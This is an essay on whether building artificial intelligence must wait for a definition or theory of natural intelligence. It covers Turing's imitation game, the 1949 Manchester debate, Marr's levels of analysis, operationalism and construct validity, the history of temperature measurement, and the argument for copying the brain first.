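# Must artificial intelligence wait for a theory of natural intelligence? Turing's imitation game and the demand for definitions

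## What is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, playing chess or holding a conversation. The first electronic computers that stored their own instructions ran in 1948 and 1949, and British scientists were already arguing, first in newspapers and then in seminar rooms, about whether such a machine could think. Some scientists and philosophers have held ever since that nobody can build an intelligent machine until somebody has defined intelligence, found out how the brain produces it, or made a working copy of a brain. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the mathematician Alan Turing declined to define "machine" and "think". He instead replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test of behaviour in which an interrogator must tell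 a machine from a human using only typed questions.

### Three demands

The case against Turing consists of at least three demands, though it often sounds like one. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The demand for a definition is that someone say what the word "intelligence" covers before anyone builds or tests a machine. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), started from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and concluded that people usually think of a machine as something without consciousness, intelligence or will. On that definition, nothing engineers built could count as a thinking machine, so the choice of definition can decide the matter in advance.

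Those who demand that natural intelligence be explained first think builders need a scientific theory of how people and animals manage to be intelligent. Such a theory does not have to start from a definition of intelligence, since a psychologist can work out how people do mental arithmetic without saying what all intelligence has in common. A philosopher can also define intelligence without knowing anything about neurons.

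The claim that AI should copy or explain the brain before trying anything else may be called the brain-first argument. Copying and explaining are different tasks. Copying is an engineering task that could in principle be done without a definition or theory of intelligence. Someone who reproduced every neuron and every connection might build a machine that behaved like the original without knowing why it worked. Turing considered a crude version of this in a 1948 report, as Gonçalves (2024) recounts in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. He described taking a man and replacing all the parts with machinery, and dismissed the method as "altogether too slow and impracticable".

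The strength of the demand also matters. A single counterexample would refute the claim that nobody *can* build an intelligent machine without a theory. It would do little to weaken the claim that working from a theory is merely quicker or safer, which has to be judged on evidence about the time and resources required and what went wrong with the alternatives.

### What a theory of natural intelligence would contain

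People who ask for a theory of intelligence seldom say what one would look like. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a useful standard in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that to understand an information-processing device completely, one has to know what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

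Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing (4 + 0 = 4), the order of the goods doesn't change the total (3 + 4 = 4 + 3), nor does paying for them in two piles (3 + (4 + 5) = (3 + 4) + 5), and returning an item for a refund brings the spending on it back to zero (4 + (−4) = 0). Marr held that these conditions define addition. Strictly, they don't quite, because adding hours on a twelve-hour clock also satisfies all four, so the specification needs to be slightly fuller. The next level down is the algorithm, such as adding Arabic numerals column by column and carrying, and the lowest level is the hardware, such as cogs or transistors. A child doing the same sum on paper may follow the same algorithm in very different hardware, and two enthusiasts once built a machine out of Tinkertoys,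 a wooden construction set, that could not be beaten at noughts and crosses.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels rather than his later three, separating the mechanism from the hardware that realises it. Here, the levels help show what each demand requires. A full theory of natural intelligence would explain which problems brains solve and why they solve those problems, what steps they use, and how neurons carry out those steps. We could copy a brain knowing only its hardware. A definition of intelligence belongs near the top level, but Marr wanted more than a definition there, since one might specify what counts as intelligent without explaining why a brain should compute one thing rather than another.

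Marr came to insist on the top level after starting at the bottom. His 1969 theory of the cerebellum proposed that each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells (its large output neurons) learns over 200 patterns. Marr later wrote that the theory might well be right but did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. Physiologists had likewise found cells that responded to the sight of a hand, but this did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector. Marr's experience therefore supports those who want theory first more than those who want to start by copying the brain. But theory did not simply come before building in his own career. He moved to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to try to do it. The difficulty of finding the edges of objects in a picture came as a surprise there,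 because people see so well that they did not suspect a problem until they tried to program it.

### What a digital computer is

The machines that started the argument were tiny. The memory of one, a test machine nicknamed the Baby, held 1,024 binary digits. According to Jones (2004), *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, the Baby was working at Manchester in June 1948, a larger Manchester prototype in April 1949, and the EDSAC at Cambridge in May 1949. Their new feature was the stored program. To give the older American ENIAC a different job, people had to set switches and re-plug cables. The new machines held instructions in the same store and the same form as numbers, so a new job needed only new symbols in the store, and a program could change its own instructions as it ran.

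Turing explained the machine by comparing it to a clerk. In 1950 "computer" could still mean a person who did sums by following a book of rules, with no authority to depart from it. The machine has a store in place of the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit that performs single operations such as adding, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. Each instruction is itself a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation. Another kind of instruction makes the machine jump to a different place in the program if a certain position contains zero, so it can repeat a few steps until a condition holds. Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the computer project at Manchester, told BBC listeners in 1951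 that the essential property of these machines was "being able to do a big job from a few instructions".

Turing then asked how much such a machine can imitate. He considered any device that moves in clicks from one definite state to another, a discrete-state machine, and gave as an example a wheel with three positions. The wheel moves on once a second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one position. Two short rules and a lamp setting describe it completely:

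| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever released | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Next position, lever holding | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

A digital computer can mimic this wheel by storing the table and a number for the current position. Each second it reads the lever, looks up the next position, stores it, and switches its own lamp on or off. Someone who sees only the lamp cannot tell the wheel from the computer. Given a different table, and enough storage and speed, the same computer can mimic a different device. Turing called machines with this property universal. The Manchester computer, with a store of about 165,000 binary digits (some 20 kilobytes), had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states, so nobody could write out its table line by line. A programmer would instead supply rules from which the computer works out each next state.

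Universality answers the objection that a computer has the wrong sort of parts to behave like some other discrete machine. It does not establish that a brain is close enough to a discrete machine for the result to apply. Turing admitted that strictly there are no discrete-state machines, since everything moves continuously, but he thought the approximation good enough. In Marr's terms, universality concerns only the hardware. The computer can run a suitable program if one exists, but universality does not show how to write it.

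### Manchester, 1949

Newspapers called the new machines "electronic brains", and the physicist Douglas Hartree, a pioneer of computing, protested in *The Times* in November 1946. In a 1949 book, he supported his objection by citing Ada Lovelace, who had said a century earlier that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces Turing's interest in learning machines to this quarrel. Turing granted that computers had so far done only what people had thought out in detail for them, but asked why anyone should always use them that way.

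Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration in London on 9 June 1949. In the lecture, *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. He also held that nobody could explain animals or people from the mechanics of nerves alone, because hormones and emotion affect what they do, so copying a perfect wiring diagram would leave something out. In a postscript of 1960 he called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

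On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at Manchester brought the parties together. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who had moved to a chair in social studies, circulated a statement beforehand, which Blum (2010) published with the minutes in *Michael Polanyi*. The statement started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Polanyi concluded that the mind, unlike any machine, can reflect on rules from outside them. Newman replied that logic would not settle the matter and that people should investigate it by experiment.

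The physiologist J. Z. Young told the meeting that neurophysiology was not progressing and that "no one knows just what to measure". This does not refute the demand for a theory of the brain, but it suggests that anyone who accepted the demand in 1949 would have had a long wait. Polanyi then argued that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the published minutes, records Turing's answer that people say this of the mind only because nobody has specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine. His reply leaves open the idea that the mind might be mechanical, but it also suggests that studying a working brain may not yield a theory of intelligence.

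Until his 1950 paper, Turing's favourite test case was chess. In his 1948 report he called the learning of languages the most impressive field for a machine, "the most human of these activities", but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement, so he settled for chess. In the 1950 paper the machine has to converse. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing's critics forced the change. Polanyi thought chess unimpressive because people can state its rules. Conversation has no such set of rules, and Jefferson, following Descartes, took speech to be what separates humans from other animals.

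The evidence for Jefferson's part is good, since Turing's own copy of the oration survives with pencil marks beside the passage on Descartes and the demand for a sonnet. The evidence for Polanyi's part is thinner, because the October minutes do not mention chess and the remark about its rules comes from a book he published in 1958. Gonçalves also places the main clash between Turing and Jefferson at a second meeting in December, partly because the October minutes show no exchange between them, but those minutes do record a short one. Turing had described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do that kind of thing, and Turing said that mathematicians do. Turing also never gave up chess entirely. The 1950 paper includes a chess problem among the interrogator's sample questions and ends by recommending both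 chess and the teaching of English as places to start.

### Large language models and the present state of AI

Turing told the Manchester meeting that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason. In his 1950 paper, he wanted the word "machine" to cover devices whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operate, because they had built them largely by experiment. Today's main AI systems fit that description rather well.

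A large language model is a program for a digital computer, but nobody writes its rules for using language. It is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The name comes from a loose likeness to nerve cells, but developers do not take the weights from any brain. The network takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To produce an answer, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the row and runs the calculation again.

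Training begins with random weights. The computer runs the network on passages from an enormous collection of text and notes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, which is 1 if the network gave the right token one chance in two, 2 for one chance in four, and about 10 for one in a thousand. The computer uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to reduce the penalty, nudges them all, and repeats the process through trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further on sample instructions with good answers, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and on problems in mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. Many systems also let the model write commands that other software carries out, so that it can run programs, read the results and try again.

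Gonçalves counts it as a scientific discovery that machines can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. This concerns what is enough for fluent language. Whether people use a similar algorithm is a separate question.

By December 2026 such systems can, in Gonçalves's judgment, pass the Turing test, the later name for Turing's game, and they produce new mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how slow certain calculations must be. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026) that an AI system at OpenAI had disproved that conjecture, a long-open problem about paths along the edges of many-dimensional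 solids. The proof passed the checking program Lean. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) described moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Judging research is harder for these systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

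## Whether inquiry must begin with a definition

One can write the demand for a definition as a short argument:

1. Nobody can look for, build or recognise a thing without being able to say what it is.
2. Nobody can say what intelligence is.
3. So nobody can look for, build or recognise an intelligent machine.

The conclusion follows only if "say what it is" means the same in both premises. In a loose sense, premise 2 is false, because almost anyone can say that intelligence has something to do with learning, understanding and solving new problems. Premise 2 is plausible in a strict sense, where saying what intelligence is means giving conditions that all intelligent things meet and nothing else does, since nobody has produced a list of such conditions that most experts accept. For the argument to work, premise 1 must also be true in this strict sense, but it groups together three activities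 that require different amounts of knowledge.

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing at all what it is. A person who knew nothing about it could not look for it, but a partial description is usually enough. Nineteenth-century doctors looked for the cause of cholera while disagreeing about whether it was a bad vapour or a living organism. They knew it only as whatever made people ill in a certain way.

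Building doesn't seem to need a strict definition either. Bakers made dough rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and developers can likewise train a large language model without defining intelligence. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that bakers could recognize bread, whereas developers may not be able to say whether their model is intelligent. But this answer no longer claims that building intelligence requires a definition, only that recognizing it does.

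People recognise faces and ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules they go by, and they agree about many clear cases of intelligence too. But competent judges disagree about other cases, such as a machine that proves theorems but has never had a body or a childhood, and skill at recognising clever people doesn't settle those disagreements. So a weaker version of premise 1 still holds, which is that people need more than examples to settle disputed cases.

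### The Socratic fallacy

Plato's Socrates asks for definitions of the virtues. Cohen's *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* describes how he does this in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder and defends this as the pious thing to do. Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure, and asks him what it is. Euthyphro offers his own prosecution as an example, but Socrates rejects the answer. He wants the one feature that makes every pious act pious, so that he can use it as a standard for judging other acts.

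In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, sets out the two propositions that Geach attributed to Socrates. One is that people who know they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for applying it. The other is that giving examples doesn't help anyone arrive at a term's meaning. Geach thought the second followed from the first, since without the criterion nobody would know that an example was genuine. He objected that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to express them. A child can know that the family dog is an animal without being able to define "animal".

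Socrates's own practice supports Geach. In the *Republic* he rejects the definition of justice as giving back what one owes, because it would not be just to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. To use that counterexample, he has to recognise an unjust act before he has a definition of justice.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, a defence of Socrates from 1998, accepts that Plato put definitions first in the *Meno*, but treats this as a harmless consequence of his theory of knowledge. The *Meno* separates knowledge from true belief. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the road, but Plato reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs that an explanation ties down. So people can hold true beliefs about which acts are pious, and use those acts as examples, before they know what piety is. This may be an adequate defence of Socrates,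 but it doesn't support demanding a definition of intelligence before building AI, because a builder can start from true beliefs.

Green, in *The “Socratic Fallacy” and the Priority of Controversy*, instead reads the demand as a rule of method, the Principle of Controversy, and denies that it is a claim about knowledge. The name suits a passage in the *Euthyphro* where Socrates remarks that people settle disagreements about number by counting, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. Disagreements about what is just or good make people angry because they have no such procedure for settling them. If one should ask for a definition when a procedure is lacking, the demand is reasonable, but an accepted procedure would do instead of a definition.

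### Using a word before defining it

Karl Popper went further than Geach and denied that definitions give us knowledge at all. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he discussed the sentence "A puppy is a young dog". As *Real and nominal definition* explains, one can read it in two directions. From left to right, it answers "What is a puppy?" and purports to give the essence of puppies. From right to left, it answers "What shall we call a young dog?" and supplies a short label for a longer phrase. Popper held that science uses definitions only as labels, so scientists could replace them all with the longer phrases and lose only brevity.

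He added that nobody can define every term before using it, because the words in each definition would need definitions too, without end. Science also does not need perfectly precise terms. "Dune" is vague, but a geologist who needs more precision can speak of dunes between 4 and 30 feet high.

The argument about endless definitions works against anyone who wants every term defined, but not against someone who wants only one troublesome word defined in terms that everybody already accepts. The dune example works because geologists have little reason to argue over whether a nine-inch heap of sand is a dune. If a law protected dunes, somebody would have to decide which heaps counted.

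In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how people can use a word to refer to something before anyone can define it. People attach the word "water" to samples, such as the stuff in rivers and rain, and use it for whatever is of the same kind. Chemists later discovered that this kind is H<sub>2</sub>O. A speaker in 1700 who talked about water was already talking about H<sub>2</sub>O, though nobody knew it then. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up. He held that this liquid would not be water, and that a visitor from 1700 who called it water would have been wrong. So people identified water by a description (clear, drinkable, falls as rain) that did not define it.

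Researchers could treat "intelligence" the same way, by pointing at people and clever animals and then finding out what they have in common. They could do this without a definition, but only if the samples share some underlying nature. Putnam pointed out that "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and "intelligence" might also cover more than one thing. His account is also a problem for anyone who wants to judge intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that behaved like an intelligent person might resemble one only on the surface, as the imagined liquid resembles water. It therefore helps those who want natural intelligence explained first at least as much as it helps Turing.

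### Letting the test be the definition

Inquiry still needs an agreed mark of success. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined two psychologists who both study aggressiveness. One uses the word for open assault on others, while the other also counts repressed hostility. The same evidence may then convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not, although neither has made a mistake of observation. Jefferson and Turing risked a similar disagreement at Manchester, since no sonnet, however good, could by itself have shown that the machine had felt the emotions Jefferson asked for.

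A drastic remedy is to treat the procedure for deciding whether a word applies as the word's meaning. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this for all scientific concepts in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had a practical reason to worry about measurement. In his laboratory at Harvard he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, which broke the existing gauges, so he had to invent new ones. Einstein's theory of relativity gave him another reason. Physicists had assumed that they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anybody would check.

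Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table by laying a ruler along it. A ruler can't reach the moon, so they time a light signal there and back. For a remote star, they can't wait for the signal to return, so they rely on longer chains of reasoning. Even measuring a moving tram with a ruler raises new questions, such as whether to run and jump on from behind or let the tram pick you up in front. Bridgman concluded that different operations give different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He allowed scientists to keep one name where two procedures overlap and agree within experimental error, but only as a practical convenience.

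Psychologists had already tried something similar with intelligence. The United States Army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and the results had started a public argument. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, objected that an intelligence test is not like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules, but have not done the same for intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to keep until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as a dogma. He then reported that people's scores changed little when they took a test again, and that people who did well on one test tended to do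 well on others.

The rest of the article shows how hard it is to stay within such a definition. Some critics complained that the tests penalised people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that intelligence is like the power of an engine, and that slow workers have less of it. But the critics were disputing whether speed belongs to intelligence at all, and he settled that by definition, without evidence. He ended by saying that intelligence is largely predetermined at five years of age, which few readers would have taken as a remark about test scores only. He also treated an ability that correlates 60 percent with intelligence as being 60 percent intelligence. By the usual calculation, which Cronbach and Meehl follow, two measures with a correlation of 0.60 share 36 percent of their variation (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36).

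### Objections and repairs

If every procedure defines its own concept, each new edition of an intelligence test measures something new, and the results of two editions can't conflict. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained in 1966 that concepts of length and temperature would multiply without end, when science aims at a simple and unified account. Bridgman's answer was that scientists should show that two procedures measure the same thing before they assume it, and the history of relativity supported this view. But he could not easily explain what scientists would be showing if the concepts meant nothing more than the procedures.

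Operationalism also implies that a test can't be wrong. If length means whatever the ruler reads, a ruler that has shrunk in the cold still gives the correct length. Physicists instead correct the reading for the change in the ruler, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes, using a theory of how solids expand. They treat length as something the ruler only indicates. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context, and in 1953 he told a conference that he had "created a Frankenstein".

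Rudolf Carnap dealt with a logical fault in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37). Suppose we define "soluble" by a test:

*x* is soluble = whenever *x* is in water, *x* dissolves.

In standard logic an "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water therefore satisfies the definition, and we have to call it soluble. Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

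If *x* is in water, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves.

This sentence classifies things that go into water but doesn't classify the match. It fixes only part of the meaning, so scientists can add another sentence for a different test of the same property. Two such sentences together imply that anything that undergoes both tests will get the same result from each, which is a claim about the world that could be false. Carnap's repair thus allows several tests for one concept and lets scientists discover that a test is faulty.

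Hempel pictured scientific concepts as knots in a net, with laws as the threads between them. As scientists find more laws, they may have to change the test they started with because it no longer fits the rest of the net. Forming concepts and forming theories then go "hand in hand".

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl brought this idea into mental testing. They had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should establish about a test before publishing it. The committee introduced the term "construct validity", the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to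 anxiety has to rule out alternatives, such as academic ambition. The claim becomes more plausible if the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly painful shocks disturb a person's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl gave a similar example for intelligence. An investigator tries seven tests, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time, finds that only four of them correlate with one another, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, for which the tester mimes the instructions, turns out to correlate strongly with those four, and the investigator has to revise that conclusion. The investigator has a definition at every stage, but each is a guess that later results can overturn. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists would be able to say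 what anxiety is once they knew all the laws about it, so the full definition would come at the end of the inquiry.

A loose net is also easy to abuse, because a tester can blame any bad result on some other part of it. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that repeated failures must count against the claim, but they gave no rule for how many. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has objected that fitting into a net is not enough, and that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

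### How people measured temperature

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gives the best example of measuring something before understanding it. People could tell hot from cold by touch, but they had no accepted theory of heat and no numerical measurements of temperature. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book, *Inventing Temperature*, set out the problem. We want to know the temperature, *X*, but can observe only something else, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. To infer *X* from *Y*, we need a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). But testing that law requires already knowing *X*, which we can't find without the law.

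People got around this gradually. They first made instruments without a scale, in which air or a liquid expanded as it grew warmer, and trusted them because their readings mostly matched what people felt by touch. Then they used the instruments to correct the sense of touch. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, feels two temperatures where the instrument shows one. Chang's rule is that a new standard should agree with the old one on the whole but may correct it in particular cases.

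Scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on thermometers. NYU's notes on *Inventing Temperature* list some early candidates, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. Boiling water was a better fixed point, but its temperature was less steady than schoolbooks suggest. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s that marked two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Around 1770, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at 100°C in metal.

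These investigators used thermometers whose makers had assumed that water always boils at 100°C. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains why these thermometers were still useful. Slightly dirty water in slightly rough vessels boiled at nearly the same temperature every time, which was consistent enough to mark a scale that people could then use to study the exceptions. In 1777, a Royal Society committee also recommended that instrument makers put the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, because the steam's temperature was steadier, though the committee did not fully understand why. In the 1880s, John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below the usual point without condensing, so the steam point had worked partly because ordinary air is dusty.

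Fixed points still left the space between them. If we mark thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water at 0 and 100 and divide each scale evenly, they disagree everywhere else:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A strict operationalist would have to say that these instruments measured three different quantities. De Luc tried to find the right one by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which ought to give a temperature halfway between, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton and others rejected this assumption because they held different theories of heat, and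 nobody could test it without a thermometer they all trusted.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault stopped relying on theories of heat and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made of different glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers with different densities of air inside agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. The test needed almost no theory, only the principle that a thing has a single temperature at any one time. It gave Regnault good grounds for rejecting mercury at high temperatures, but it could not prove that air thermometers were accurate. Instruments can agree and all be wrong, and a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by nearly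 3 degrees at around 320°C.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, brought theory back into the measurement of temperature. He used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and revised the definition after James Joule's work on turning mechanical work into heat. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts how Thomson and Joule then linked the abstract scale to real gas thermometers, which made the assumptions behind those thermometers explicit enough for others to correct. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn more, and use what they learn to improve the standard. The kelvin's exact definition in terms of a physical constant came into force in 2019, some four centuries after the first thermometers.

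### Is intelligence like temperature?

Intelligence testing started in much the same way. Psychologists kept Alfred Binet's test for children because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955 Cronbach and Meehl thought that if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists should trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers or held the child back. They compared this to trusting a thermometer over the hand. The comparison supports building and testing before anyone has a definition, but the tests had weaker evidence behind them than the thermometer did. By the time scientists trusted the thermometer over the hand without question, its readings fitted a large body of laws about melting, gases and engines, while the intelligence test had only correlations with school marks and other tests.

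Temperature also has a natural order. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, and if one body warms a second and the second warms a third, the first also warms the third. Nobody has found anything that orders minds in this way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators outdo people at arithmetic. To say whether bats, people or calculators are more intelligent overall, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and physicists never had to make such a decision about heat.

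Intelligence may not be a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joel Michell's charge that psychologists have never seriously tested whether the attributes they put numbers on have the structure of quantities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that statistical models of test answers do test this indirectly, because the models can fail to fit. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, cover so many things that a single number loses part of the meaning, and a table of several measures serves better. Intelligence may well be one of these concepts.

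Machines raise a further difficulty, which Bridgman would have recognised, because a test may be unreliable outside the conditions it was developed for. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877°F for one furnace, which was far too high. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, his critics' methods were no better established than his, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Psychologists developed their tests on people, in whom a large vocabulary tends to go with skill at puzzles. These abilities may not go together in a machine, so we may learn much less about a machine than about a person from a high score on one human test. Developers can also train a machine on the very type of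 question it will face, a problem that has no equivalent in measuring temperature.

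## The argument for copying the brain first

Someone can give up on defining intelligence and still think that builders should begin with the brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, gave the reasoning in a few lines. They worked at DeepMind, the London AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded, and they wanted AI researchers to take more ideas from neuroscience. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

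1. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence.
2. The range of possible designs for a machine is vast, and very few of them would be intelligent.
3. Nobody has a theory that shows where in this range to look.
4. Without a theory, the best place to start searching such a range is the one known success.
5. So people who want to build an intelligent machine should start from the brain until they have a theory.

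Premise 1 was hard to dispute in 2017. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion twenty years earlier, but it could only play chess. Large language models have made the premise easier to dispute, since a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. If such a model is generally intelligent, it is a second example, and by the reasoning of premise 4 it would be as good a place to start as the brain. Someone who denies that it is generally intelligent has to say what it lacks, which brings back part of the demand for a definition.

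Premise 2 is surely true of designs picked at random, since nearly all random programs crash or do nothing of interest. But the difficulty of a search also depends on what the searcher learns from each failure. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. A thief has no hope of opening it if it gives no sign until every dial is right, but needs at most 200 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. Training a neural network is more like opening the lock that clicks, because every poor prediction shows which way to adjust each weight. Developers still have to choose the type of network and the task to train it on, and they get no such signal when they choose well.

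Premise 4 assumes that a searcher can reach designs close to the brain's, which may not be true for an engineer who works with chips instead of cells. Even if intelligent designs are rare, there may be several, and somebody may find one that has little in common with a brain. The argument can therefore show that the brain is a good place to start, but not that every other route will fail. Hassabis and colleagues accepted this, calling biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement" and adding that what works is ultimately all that matters to an engineer.

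### Emulating, borrowing and explaining

People who accept the argument disagree about what starting from the brain involves. The most literal approach is to build a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its parts and wiring, and to work out how the brain produces intelligence later.

Turing considered a related idea in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which was to replace a man part by part with machinery. The artificial man would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and some sort of electronic brain. It would be immense, and it would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, at some danger to the public. Even then it would know nothing of food, sex or sport. Turing still thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, and objected to it only on practical grounds. He also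 saw little point in making electrical copies of nerves, which he compared to cars that walk on legs. His method still requires some understanding of what is being replaced. A television camera does the job of an eye without copying one, so somebody has to know what each part is for.

A second version is to borrow the brain's algorithms and ignore its hardware. Hassabis defended it in 2012, when *Nature* printed four short answers to the question of whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence, for the centenary of Turing's birth. Brooks took the opposite side. Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of ideas, although scientists now had tools that Turing lacked, such as brain scanners and ways of switching neurons on and off with light. He wanted AI researchers to run neuroscience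 experiments themselves, on questions such as how people form concepts from what they see and hear. He thought the answer to that question would let them tie the symbols in a machine's language to the world.

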